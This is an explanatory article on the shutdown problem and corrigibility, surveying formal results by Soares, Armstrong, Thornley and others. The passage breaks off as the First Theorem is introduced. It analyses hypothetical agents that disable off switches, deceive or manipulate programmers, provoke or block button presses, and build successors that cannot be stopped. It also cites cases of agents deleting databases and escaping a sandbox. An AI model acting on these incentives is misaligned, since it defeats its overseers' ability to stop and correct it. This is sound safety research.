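# What formal results on the shutdown problem imply for task-limited AI

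## Task-limited AI, sovereign AI and the shutdown problem

Task-limited AI is a proposed kind of advanced artificial intelligence that carries out bounded tasks for its operators and stops, or accepts correction, when they tell it to. The main alternative is sovereign AI, which acts on its own judgement of what is good and which no operator can overrule. The difference matters most for machines capable enough to interfere with their own off switch. For those machines, the task-limited approach faces the shutdown problem, which is the problem of how to design a capable agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to influence whether the button is pressed, and otherwise works competently. Researchers have been proving theorems about this problem since 2015, most of them discouraging.

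### Two strategies

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on a dispute between two AI safety groups, describes two ways to succeed. People can either build an AI so good that they never want to stop or redirect it, or build one that they can stop and redirect when it goes wrong.

The sovereign strategy depends on value loading, which means giving an AI goals that match human values well enough for people to trust it without correction. According to Astral Codex Ten, such an AI would obey an order to shut down only if the best version of the person giving the order really wanted it to, and in that case it would have shut itself down before anyone asked. The other strategy is for builders who expect to get the goals wrong. They run the AI, see the fault, stop it, fix it and try again, and perhaps after ten thousand rounds they have one they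 could trust as a sovereign. A builder could therefore pursue both strategies, using an AI that accepts shutdown to develop a sovereign that may refuse it.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. Bostrom thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns. A useful genie would follow the intention behind a command rather than its wording, and a genie that understood its owner that well could usually predict the next command, so waiting for it would add little. He also doubted that an order to stop would be reliable. It would work on a genie that had merely misunderstood, but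 a genie whose final goal was to complete its present command would treat the new order as an obstacle, which is most of the shutdown problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopted the idea of the genie and called it "task-directed AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, which hosted much of his writing on the subject, defines it as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. Here, a task is limited in a fairly exact sense if the AGI can complete it with bounded effort and resources, and using more would not make the completed task rank higher in its preferences. Painting one car pink is a limited task, unlike making as many pink cars as possible. Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) describes the aim as an AI that can paint all cars pink without filling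 the reachable universe with pink cars.

A task-limited AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign for four reasons. It can question its user before and during the job. It needs only as much power as the job takes, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its work comes to an end. And describing one job properly (curing cancer, say, without killing the patients or causing other damage) may be simpler than describing everything that people value. Most of these advantages are conditional. Asking the user about an ambiguous order helps only if the AI notices the ambiguity, and capping its power helps only if someone solves the safety problems that the cap raises. Arbital describes the reduction in difficulty as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and even that much is disputed.

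The strategy also has a political drawback, because whoever gives the orders holds enormous power for as long as the machine runs. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes autonomous AGI, which neither requires nor accepts further direction, as the hardest kind to build safely but the one with the least moral hazard.

Yudkowsky wanted a task-limited AI that could perform what he calls pivotal acts, actions large enough to improve humanity's prospects. People could then get through the dangerous period with a limited machine and leave value loading for later. This requirement rules out one easy way to make the machine safe, which is to keep it too weak to cause trouble.

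Limiting an AI's task also does not limit the means it uses. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) collects some recent cases. An AI agent doing a routine job for a company ran into a problem and ended up deleting the company's database and all its backups. An unreleased OpenAI model that was given a hacking test escaped its isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. A third agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. All three completed their tasks. Using bad means to complete a limited task is a different failure from refusing to stop, but these cases suggest why an operator would want a stop order that works.

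### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Decision theorists describe an agent's goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to every way things might go, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, calls each complete sequence of states and actions a trajectory. An agent seldom knows which trajectory an action will lead to, so it chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible trajectories, each with the probability the agent assigns to it, accurate or not. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its trajectories' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. An expected utility maximiser takes the action whose lottery has the highest expected utility.

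Suppose an office sends a robot for coffee. Its utility function assigns 10 if hot coffee arrives, 9 if lukewarm coffee arrives and 0 if no coffee arrives. The robot believes there is a one-in-five chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it spends a minute disabling the switch, the coffee is certain to arrive but will be lukewarm, so its expected utility is 9. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though its utility function assigns no value to survival.

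The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Suppose finishing the job is worth u, not finishing it is worth nothing, the chance of a shutdown is p, and disabling the switch lowers utility by c. The robot then disables the switch whenever u − c is greater than (1 − p)u, or equivalently whenever c is less than pu. Reducing the risk of shutdown doesn't change the robot's choice if the switch also becomes easier to disable, so that c stays below pu. Doubling every utility, or adding five to all of them, doesn't change any choice either. This freedom to pick the scale and zero point is harmless with one utility function, but it causes difficulty when a designer has to combine two.

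Thornley requires only that the agent act as if it had beliefs and preferences, in the way a chess program acts as if it wanted checkmate, so saying that a robot "believes" or "wants" something needn't imply that it has an inner life.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an essay on Steve Omohundro's website, uses a chess robot to answer the common reassurance that people can always unplug a machine. A future in which the robot is unplugged contains no games of chess, so it has very low utility for the robot. The robot therefore acquires the subgoal of preventing people from unplugging it and, if the roboticist keeps trying, of killing the roboticist, since a utility function about chess doesn't penalize murder. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew understood the logic easily, while some adults in his audiences stood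 up and shouted.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) presents two theses that broaden the argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including staying in operation. The best-known version of this last point is a line by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Thornley quotes, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

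Fetching coffee is a bounded task that has a clear end and needs little effort, but the robot still gains by protecting its off switch until the cup is on the desk. Bounding the task may shorten the period in which the robot has a reason to resist shutdown, and may limit how much it gains by resisting, but does not remove the reason.

The argument applies only to agents that know about the shutdown button, can do something about it and choose actions for their consequences. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, has a goal of sorts, but its makers can shut it down at any time. As Thornley points out, it doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to prevent them. The argument also covers "almost any goal" rather than every goal. If shutdown serves an agent's goal, the agent has an incentive to get someone to press the button, which is no safer than resisting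 shutdown.

### What a corrigible agent must do

Builders who accept that their first attempt at a goal will contain mistakes need an agent that lets them fix those mistakes. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four requirements. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers that they are broken. Finally, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it creates new systems or rewrites itself, so that any successor agent is also corrigible.

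Soares and colleagues want an agent that never has an incentive to deceive its programmers or block the shutdown button. They reject keeping the original goal and adding penalties for such behavior, because an agent that would still gain from misleading its programmers has a reason to search for some exotic way of doing so that falls outside the penalty's definition of deception. The search might fail, but a design that leads the agent to run it is already flawed. They compare the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

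All four parts together were too much to formalise at once, so the paper takes up shutdown as a miniature. The point was never to bolt literal buttons onto real machines. Shutdown is just the crudest form of correction, and simple enough to write down. The programmers have a work goal, U_N, the utility function they want the agent to follow while nobody has pressed the button, and a shutdown goal, U_S, which rewards shutting down after somebody has. They need to combine these into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

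1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the pressing in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successor agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Without requirement 5 the problem is trivial, since a machine that does nothing meets the rest. Requirement 3 matters because an agent that gains from the button being pressed but cannot reach it might deliberately do something frightening so that the programmers press it. Requirements 2 and 3 together constrain how U values shutdown, since the agent resists shutdown if the value is too low and tries to cause it if the value is too high. The natural remedy is utility indifference, which adjusts the utilities so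 that the agent expects equal value whether or not the button is pressed, but it has failures of its own. The paper also takes U_S, which requirement 1 depends on, as given, though it acknowledges that properly defining safe shutdown is a hard problem.

In the paper, U_N is a first attempt to specify the programmers' goals, and it is untrusted because it may be flawed. If U_N were perfect, the shutdown button would be nearly pointless. The button is there in case U_N is wrong, so a design that behaves well only when U_N is right defeats the button's purpose. Soares and colleagues knew of no U that met all five requirements.

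### Thornley's version of the problem

Thornley restates the shutdown problem as the task of designing an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and (3) otherwise pursues goals competently. An agent that shuts down when people want it to is "shutdownable", and one that meets the third condition is "useful". Thornley insists on both because, if safe agents are useless, developers may build useful ones that nobody can shut down.

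Work on the shutdown problem has the same motive as work on task-limited AI. An agent that always did what people wanted would shut down whenever they wanted, so no special theory would be needed. But such an agent is hard to build, because human preferences are complicated and the engineers who train today's most capable systems have little idea of what goes on inside them. Thornley adds in a footnote that people may also change their minds. A machine that still pursued their old preferences could be hard to redirect, and a working shutdown button would let them replace it.

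Thornley's formulation includes requirement 1 from Soares and colleagues' list, combines 2 and 3, and keeps a looser form of 5. It omits requirement 4, on successor agents, as well as the duties to repair a broken button and to let programmers modify the agent rather than merely stop it. However, Thornley's framework covers a wider range of agents. Soares and colleagues consider only agents that maximise expected utility, while Thornley assumes only that the agent has preferences between lotteries, which need not fit any utility function.

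Anything that meets all five requirements also solves Thornley's problem, so an obstacle to solving Thornley's problem is also an obstacle to meeting all five. But a solution to Thornley's problem need not meet all five, because an agent could satisfy his three conditions perfectly and still write a helper program that has no off switch.

### What the task-limited strategy is supposed to save

The case for bounded tasks is that builders don't have to load human values into the AI. But people can misdescribe a task too, and an AI powerful enough to be worth building could do great harm before finishing a badly described one. The strategy therefore depends on the AI obeying an order to stop, which requires corrigibility, or at least the part of it that concerns shutdown.

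In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of difficulties, Yudkowsky is pessimistic about both strategies. He thinks loading values into a sovereign is out of reach on a first try because what people really value is too strange and complicated to teach. He considers corrigibility less hopeless but still unworkable, because it conflicts with how a capable planner reasons. MIRI's researchers looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown without trying to cause it, and he reports that they did not find one. He also warns against blurring the two approaches, which fail for different reasons. People can easily do this by proposing an off switch when told that human values are too complex to load, then proposing good values when told that the off switch is hard.

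If task-limited AI needs corrigibility, and corrigibility is hard to state formally, then an AI that isn't loaded with human values may be no easier to design than one that is. Whether it is easier depends partly on why the search for a formula has failed. Corrigibility may be out of reach for any capable agent, or a utility function may be the wrong place to encode it.

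## Why balancing a work goal against a shutdown goal fails

The most direct way to build an agent that works but shuts down on command is to have it follow the work goal, U_N, while the button is unpressed and the shutdown goal, U_S, once someone presses it. Soares and colleagues tried this in nearly the simplest model that still contains the problem. They found that unless the two goals balance almost exactly, the agent gains by interfering with the button. A formula that keeps the goals in balance removes that gain but introduces two new faults, and later repairs have tended to fix one fault and reveal another.

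### A model with three steps

The agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent learns which from an observation, o. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. Its utility function U assigns a number to each combination of a1, o and a2.

Manipulation is possible because the agent's first action can affect the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. The agent might do honest work, lie to the programmers, or glue the button in place. To choose, it works out which second action it would take after each possible pair of first action and observation. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility given those later choices.

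The simplest combined utility function just switches between the two goals:

- if nobody presses the button, U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2)
- if somebody presses it, U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2)

Suppose U_S gives a fixed reward c for shutting down and less for anything else. After the button is pressed, the agent shuts down, which satisfies requirement 1. The size of c wouldn't matter if U_S were the agent's only goal, but here the agent weighs c against what it expects to get from working.

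### Too small a reward, or too large

Say honest work is worth 100 under U_N if nobody presses the button, and the agent thinks a press is 50% likely. It could instead deceive the programmers about how things are going. Deception costs it 5, leaving 95, and lowers the chance of a press to 10%. The expected utilities are:

- honest work: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × c = 50 + 0.5c
- preventing a press: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × c = 85.5 + 0.1c

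Deception wins whenever c is below 88.75. Now suppose the agent could also, again at a cost of 5, alarm the programmers so badly that the chance of a press rises to 90%:

- causing a press: 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × c = 9.5 + 0.9c

This beats honest work whenever c is above 101.25. Only a reward between 88.75 and 101.25 leaves the agent with no reason to interfere.

Theorems 1 and 2 of Soares and colleagues generalize this result. Theorem 1 covers any manipulative action that scores lower than honest work under U_N and lowers the chance of a press. The agent prefers such an action to honest work whenever the shutdown reward is below a certain threshold. That threshold is the value of the manipulative action minus (c × p ÷ d), where c is the value lost by manipulating, p is the chance of no press after honest work, and d is the change in the chance of a press. In the example, it is 95 − (5 × 0.5 ÷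 0.4) = 88.75. Theorem 2 covers manipulative actions that raise the chance of a press. The agent prefers these when the shutdown reward is above a threshold given by the same formula with a plus sign in place of the minus. Neither theorem defines manipulation. An agent that takes extra trouble to make its helper programs stoppable may reassure the programmers, and so lower the chance of a press in exchange for a lower score under U_N, without manipulating anyone.

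The range of safe rewards narrows as the agent loses less utility by manipulating people. If it loses 1 unit, the range runs from 97.75 to 100.25, and if it loses nothing, only a reward of exactly 100 is safe. More capable agents can presumably fool people more easily, so designers have the least room for error with the most capable agents, which are also the ones they most need to be able to stop.

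A designer could set the reward equal to the most that the agent can get under U_N without a press, which is 100 here. But the designer would have to know that figure in advance, and it would have to stay constant. Suppose the designer chooses 95, well inside the safe range, and a setback then cuts the value of honest work to 60. The safe range is now 48.75 to 61.25. Honest work has an expected utility of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 95 = 77.5, while causing a press has 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 95 = 91, so the agent seeks shutdown. If a windfall instead raises the value of honest work to 200, a reward of 95 is far too low and the agent tries to prevent a press.

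### A reward that moves with the agent's prospects

One of the paper's authors, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already proposed utility indifference as a way of keeping the two sides level. Soares and colleagues adapted it to their model by adding a correction term, f, to the shutdown goal:

- if nobody presses the button, U = U_N
- if somebody presses it, U = U_S + f(a1)
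- f(a1) = E[U_N given no press] − E[U_S given a press]

Here E is the expected value given that the agent has taken action a1. After a press, the first term of f adds the value the agent would have expected without one, so the agent loses nothing from a press. The second term subtracts the value the agent expects from shutting down, so it gains nothing either.

The term f depends only on the first action, so it is a constant by the time the agent chooses its second. Adding a constant to every option doesn't change which is best, so the second action doesn't depend on f. The definition is therefore not circular, even though E[U_S] depends on the second action and the agent chooses that action using U, which contains f. This also proves Theorem 3, under which an agent that observes a press chooses its second action exactly as a U_S maximiser would.

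Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Without a press, the agent's expected utility is E[U_N given no press]. With a press, it is E[U_S given a press] plus f, and the two U_S terms cancel, which again leaves E[U_N given no press]. The chance of a press therefore drops out of the calculation, and the agent will not give up any U_N, however little, to change it. In the worked example, honest work is now worth 100 with or without a press, and either manipulation is worth 95. After the setback, the figures are 60 and 55, without any retuning. An agent that acts over more steps would need a correction for every partial history of actions and observations, based on the same idea.

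Theorem 5 shows that until the agent learns whether the programmers have pressed the button, it acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes they won't. If they don't, it continues as a U_N maximiser. This sounds like requirement 5, and Theorem 4 sounds like requirements 2 and 3. The trouble comes from the agent acting as if the programmers won't press the button.

### Successors with no off switch

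An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has no use for a working button. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing the software that controls heavy machinery for a construction project. It could make the machinery stop safely when somebody presses the button, but writing the software that way takes a little longer.

In an invented example, the project is worth 99 under U_N with the halting code and 100 without it. After a shutdown button press, U_S is 50 if the machinery halts safely and −1,000 if it keeps running.

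- With the halting code, f is 99 − 50 = 49, so the agent's total after a press is 50 + 49 = 99.
- Without it, f is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so the total after a press is −1,000 + 1,100 = 100.

The agent leaves the code out because the correction fully offsets any loss this causes under U_S. By Theorem 6, this holds however small the benefit under U_N and however large the loss under U_S. The same applies when the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites itself, so requirement 4 fails completely.

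This fault is hard to separate from the method's main advantage. Theorem 5 shows that the agent behaves like a true U_N maximiser that expects the button not to be pressed, and such a maximiser would also leave the code out.

An indifferent AI has no motive to protect the shutdown button's machinery and may dismantle it for raw materials, without meaning to resist shutdown. Armstrong (2015) concedes this in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* and recommends combining indifference with more active safeguards.

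### Pressing the button to win a coin toss

The other fault concerns requirements 2 and 3, which Theorem 4 seemed to guarantee. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, which has an expected utility of 5, or build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. The correction term then gives the agent the same 10 when the coin lands tails and the arm shuts it down. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10, even though it doesn't affect the coin.

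Soares and colleagues compare this to a familiar objection to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it is evidence for rather than what it causes. The philosopher David Lewis called the resulting policy "managing the news".

An arm that presses a button is harmless, but an agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to provoking a press by doing something destructive whenever it receives bad news. The agent also has reason to alter the programmers if they tend to shut it down after events that U_N rates as very good, perhaps because U_N is wrong, so that they don't. Theorem 4 rules out accepting a loss to change how likely a press is, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing which outcomes coincide with a press.

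The same distortion affects ordinary bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a later forum post, considers an agent whose work goal is to make paperclips. The agent is offered a bet that creates one paperclip if the shutdown button isn't pressed and destroys a million if it is. The bet can't influence whether the button is pressed. The agent accepts even when the button is almost certain to be pressed.

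### Armstrong's earlier offset

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from a cruder safeguard, in which a person sits in a room with a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. If the AI objected to being destroyed, it would seize the explosives or the person before defecting. It would probably skip that step if it valued its destruction as much as a successful defection, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

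Armstrong's method makes the agent indifferent to a random event instead of to the person's decision. In the 2015 version, a button sends a signal along a wire, and a random gate on the wire either passes the signal or blocks it. For possible worlds that share a history up to the gate, the method changes the utility of each world in which the signal passes. It adds the average utility of the worlds in which the gate blocks the signal and subtracts the average of those in which it passes, which makes the two averages equal. The agent's earlier decisions then no longer depend on the gate's odds, and the engineers can set those odds so that shutdown almost always works.

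Designers can do this without understanding the agent's utility function, which was much of the appeal. They also don't have to give the AI a false belief. People had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would ever press the button, but Armstrong thought this was hard to define and worried about how a false belief might affect a potential superintelligence.

The gate removes the agent's reason to build the arm. The agent plans for the case in which the gate blocks the signal, and an arm that presses the button on tails doesn't change how often tails comes up in that case, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. But this way of planning should also make the agent willing to bet at any odds that the gate will block the signal. *forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) summarises an analysis by Benja Fallenstein, who also co-wrote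 the 2015 paper. Fallenstein found that Armstrong's approach avoids the exact problem in that paper but still in effect shifts the agent's probabilities, which leads it to do stupid things.

It is less clear whether the approach does any better on successors. Arbital's *Utility indifference* reports an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein that it does not. In Arbital's notation, the offset θ is the best the agent could expect under the work goal minus the best it could expect under the shutdown goal, and the agent recalculates θ as its situation changes. If its utility function uses only the present θ, the agent disapproves of the choices its future self will make with a different one. If its utility function already allows for future values of θ, then anything that ruins performance under the shutdown goal raises θ to match, and the agent ignores the shutdown goal altogether. Soares and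 colleagues thought Armstrong's version escaped this failure, but Armstrong listed it in the 2015 paper among the issues a small tweak might resolve. His formula subtracts the value of the shutdown case, so Arbital's argument appears to apply. Armstrong had warned in 2010 that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent would need great care.

The 2015 paper also extends indifference from shutdown to any change of goal. When a signal arrives, an agent that maximises u switches to maximising v. At the switch, it receives the utility it would have expected under u if the signal had failed, and loses the utility it expects under v. It then has no reason to hasten or delay the change, but it can't prepare for it either. Suppose it can secure a gain of 5 for u today or 6 tomorrow, and its goal will change tonight. It waits for the 6 but never collects it, because by tomorrow it no longer cares about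 u. It will also give up anything it may value in future for a tiny gain now. Armstrong calls this a feature of the setup, since indifference requires it, but grants that the behaviour may be undesirable.

### Fixed weights and the asteroid

Indifference in these forms makes the agent plan for one case only. An obvious alternative is to make it plan for both, in fixed proportions. Until somebody presses the button, the agent could rate each action by

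0.75 × E[U_N given no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S given a press]

whatever the real chance of a press. Changing that chance would gain it nothing by itself, because the weights stay where they are. And since the shutdown goal now counts for something, the agent would write the halting code for its machinery. With the numbers used earlier, including the code scores 86.75 and omitting it scores −175.

But conditioning on the button still lets the agent manage the news. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of striking the Earth, which is very bad under U_N. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if, and only if, the asteroid strikes. The asteroid then misses in every case where the button stays unpressed. If U_N gives 100 for a miss and 0 for a strike, the commitment raises the work goal's contribution to the total from 0.75 to 75. The agent behaves as if it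 had cut the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%, when it has only arranged to shut down if the asteroid strikes. Similarly, if it held a lottery ticket, it could commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and it would treat that as a 75% chance of winning.

### Looking for a stable plan

The 25% figure was arbitrary. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor looked for a rule under which the weight on a press would equal its actual probability. The agent picks a plan and works out the probability of a press under that plan. It then checks whether the plan is stable, meaning that it is still the best one available when that probability is held fixed.

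Arbital first considers a simple version that conditions on the button as fixed weighting does, and says this version probably has no stable plan in many cases. The asteroid example shows why, if both goals count a strike as equally bad. Suppose the agent plans to press the button exactly when the asteroid strikes, which makes a press 99% likely. With the weight on a press fixed at 99%, the agent would do better to press exactly when the asteroid misses, since this seems to reduce the chance of a strike to 1%. But the real chance of a press under the new plan is 1%, and with that weight the old plan looks better again.

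Olah and Taylor's own version appears in *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. As before, the agent calculates the probability of a button press given its plan. It then compares the alternatives as if something outside normal cause and effect would set the button, with that same probability of a press. Building an arm or making a commitment becomes pointless, because nothing the agent does can affect whether this imagined button is pressed. If the agent can choose between actions at random, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a stable choice exists.

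A stable choice may still be a bad one. The post describes a ten-step game in which, at each step, the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy it. A human will press the button if the agent makes eight paperclips. If the button is never pressed, the agent scores a point for each paperclip. If it is pressed, the agent scores a point for each step it spends shut down. Making seven paperclips and stopping would score 7. A reader calculated in the comments that the agent would instead keep making paperclips until the human presses the button with probability 5/9, and shut down immediately with probability 4/9. The agent expects about 5.6 points from this plan but would average only about 1.1, because the human always presses the button if the agent keeps working and never does if it shuts down immediately.

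The rule also makes the agent ignore signs that a press is coming. In another example from the comments, the agent sees a fair coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The human presses the button if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip scores 3 if there is a press, a staple scores 2 if there isn't, and anything else scores nothing. The agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5. But it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5, because the rule doesn't let it treat the coin as evidence about the imagined button. One commenter thought the rule should produce this behavior. Another wanted an agent that could see its programmers preparing to shut it down, take this as a sign that its goal was wrong, and start winding down safely.

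### Letting a rare event decide

A different approach ties the agent's utility to something it can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise, an agent whose reward depends on the event may rig it.

In the paper's example, a robot works at a concert venue. Its job at the door is to give wristbands to people it believes are old enough to drink. It loses a point if it asks for identification. A human spot-checks 1% of the remaining visitors, and the robot also loses a point if the human catches a mistake. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. The robot gives everybody a wristband, because each one leads to a sale worth a point and brings a penalty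 less than 1% of the time.

One solution is to make the bar reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's identification. The robot can't change that answer, so it goes back to giving wristbands only to people it believes are adults. This doesn't help with a shutdown button, as Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise, because people want to control the agent through what actually happens. Their alternative is to reward or penalise the robot for a drink only when a human has checked the customer's identification. These checks are rare, but the robot can't predict or rig them.

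*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* applies this idea to a shutdown button. There is a tiny chance that a hidden mechanism jams the button so that nobody can press it, and an equal chance that another presses it automatically. Otherwise the button works as usual. The agent's utility function counts the work goal only if the button has jammed, and the shutdown goal only if the second mechanism has pressed it. The agent can see whether the button is down but not why. If it is down, it can't have jammed, so only the shutdown goal could count and the agent shuts down. The agent has no reason to press the button or guard it, because neither would make a difference in the two cases its utility function counts.

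However, the agent behaves as if whether the button is pressed had nothing to do with whether anyone wants to press it, and it will accept bets that make sense only on that assumption. It also plans for the case in which people press the button, find that it is jammed and turn to bombs. Since bombs would interfere with the work goal, the agent has a motive to keep people from resisting after the button fails, for instance through psychological manipulation. The post attributes both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all of the actual probability, and notes that they also affect Olah and Taylor's rule.

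Some simple learning programs avoid the difficulty because they can't represent it. As Arbital recounts, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied whether reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards, would learn to resist a button that temporarily overrides their actions. Q-learning, a common method, does not, because it values a situation by the best the program could do from there, and an interruption doesn't lower that estimate. Another method, Sarsa, learns from what actually happened next, so it may learn to avoid places where interruptions occur, but a small change fixes this. Neither result covers an agent that understands what the button does and can rewrite its own code.

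### Indifference against sensible betting

So many of these designs end in bad bets that they may share a cause. *An Impossibility Proof* identifies one by showing that two attractive conditions conflict. Under the *sane pure bets* condition, if two actions make a given event, such as a shutdown, equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. Under the *weak indifference* condition, if one action has the higher expected utility both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer that action even if it changes the chance of the event. An agent that violated this second condition would in effect accept lower expected utility to influence the event.

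In the proof, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier also campaigns for peace and will probably persuade the country he visits to surrender. He charges a small fee to carry a bet against that country. In the plans below, the first letter is the courier's destination and the second is the side the agent bets on.

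| Plan | Value if Northland wins | Value if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| NS | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Sane betting requires the agent to prefer NS to NN, because NS has the same odds of victory and a higher expected value. Weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS, because SS is worth 0.1 more whoever wins. By the same two steps, it must prefer SN to SS and NN to SN, which makes its preferences circular. The post shows how to build a similar case for any utility function that doesn't rate every outcome the same.

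*An Impossibility Proof* therefore rules out agents that always meet both conditions and have no circular preferences. A good design might still solve the shutdown problem by breaking one of the conditions in a limited and harmless way. One reader argued that designers shouldn't want the betting condition at all. An AI that could raise human intelligence might do it through careful trials, or more quickly with a virus that also made people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Both plans could make a press of the shutdown button extremely unlikely, and the virus could score higher on the work goal, so the condition would favour the virus.

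### What a working off switch is worth, and what it should do

Halting code takes time to write and computing power to run, so requirement 4, on successors, conflicts with requirement 5, on maximising U_N, whenever keeping machinery stoppable uses resources that could otherwise serve U_N. Soares and colleagues ask how much work an agent should give up to keep machinery stoppable, but give no figure. Theorem 6 describes an agent that gives up none. An agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour regardless of the resources required might spend enormous amounts of them repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The acceptable answers lie somewhere between these extremes, and choosing one requires judging how much work to give up for how much safety. U_N, an untrusted first attempt, provides no basis for that judgement.

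Even with a perfect way of combining the goals, we would still have to specify the shutdown goal. A program that runs on one computer and has hardly affected the outside world might only need to save its state to disk and switch off the power. The goal is harder to specify for an agent that is partway through constructing a building. If the agent stops controlling its heavy machinery immediately, it may endanger people nearby. If it first has to dismantle what it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days after the order to stop. If it has to dispose of dangerous materials, a capable agent may find a way to do so that satisfies the wording of the instruction but defeats its purpose. Arbital describes the goal as halting current tasks in a way that minimises their further impact and then becoming inactive, but specifying this exactly would require defining what counts as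 impact.

### What the theorems establish

Theorems 1 and 2 show that a fixed shutdown reward fails when it is too low or too high for the manipulations available. Theorems 3 to 6 concern only the formula with the correction term f, and the coin example is a counterexample to that formula. None of these results proves that every utility function must violate one of the five requirements. Soares and colleagues concluded that perhaps no simple combination of this form would work. They thought some kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the news-managing problem, considered the successor problem harder, and accepted that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

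The 2015 forum digest reports that Fallenstein later considered whether the result could extend to every way of combining the two goals, and concluded that the question wasn't quite well formed. If "maximise U_N until somebody presses the button" has the same meaning as in Theorem 5, it completely determines the agent's choices, so any other utility function that meets the demand leads to the same choices and the same faults. Any other meaning would have to be specified, and no proof can settle which meaning is right.

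The five requirements are still in use, although earlier constructions failed to meet them. Nayebi (2026) takes them as the definition of corrigibility, and some later designs come with their own proofs. A broader negative result needs premises about agents in general rather than about a particular formula. Thornley's three theorems start from such premises, namely conditions on what an agent prefers.

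## Three theorems about preferences and the shutdown button

Thornley proves that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, most of which look harmless, will often try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. He calls this kind of work constructive decision theory. It asks how people want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way, whereas decision theorists usually ask how agents do choose or how rational agents would.

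The theorems are built on weak preference. An agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. If it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, it prefers X outright. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent, and if it weakly prefers neither, it has a preferential gap. A small bonus shows the difference between indifference and a gap. Someone indifferent between two ten-pound notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but someone torn between a career in law and one in music will probably still be torn if the law firm adds a hundred pounds to the salary.

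Thornley also assumes that preferences govern behaviour, so an agent never chooses an action if it prefers another that is available.

### A choice that changes only the odds

The First Theorem concerns what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three options:

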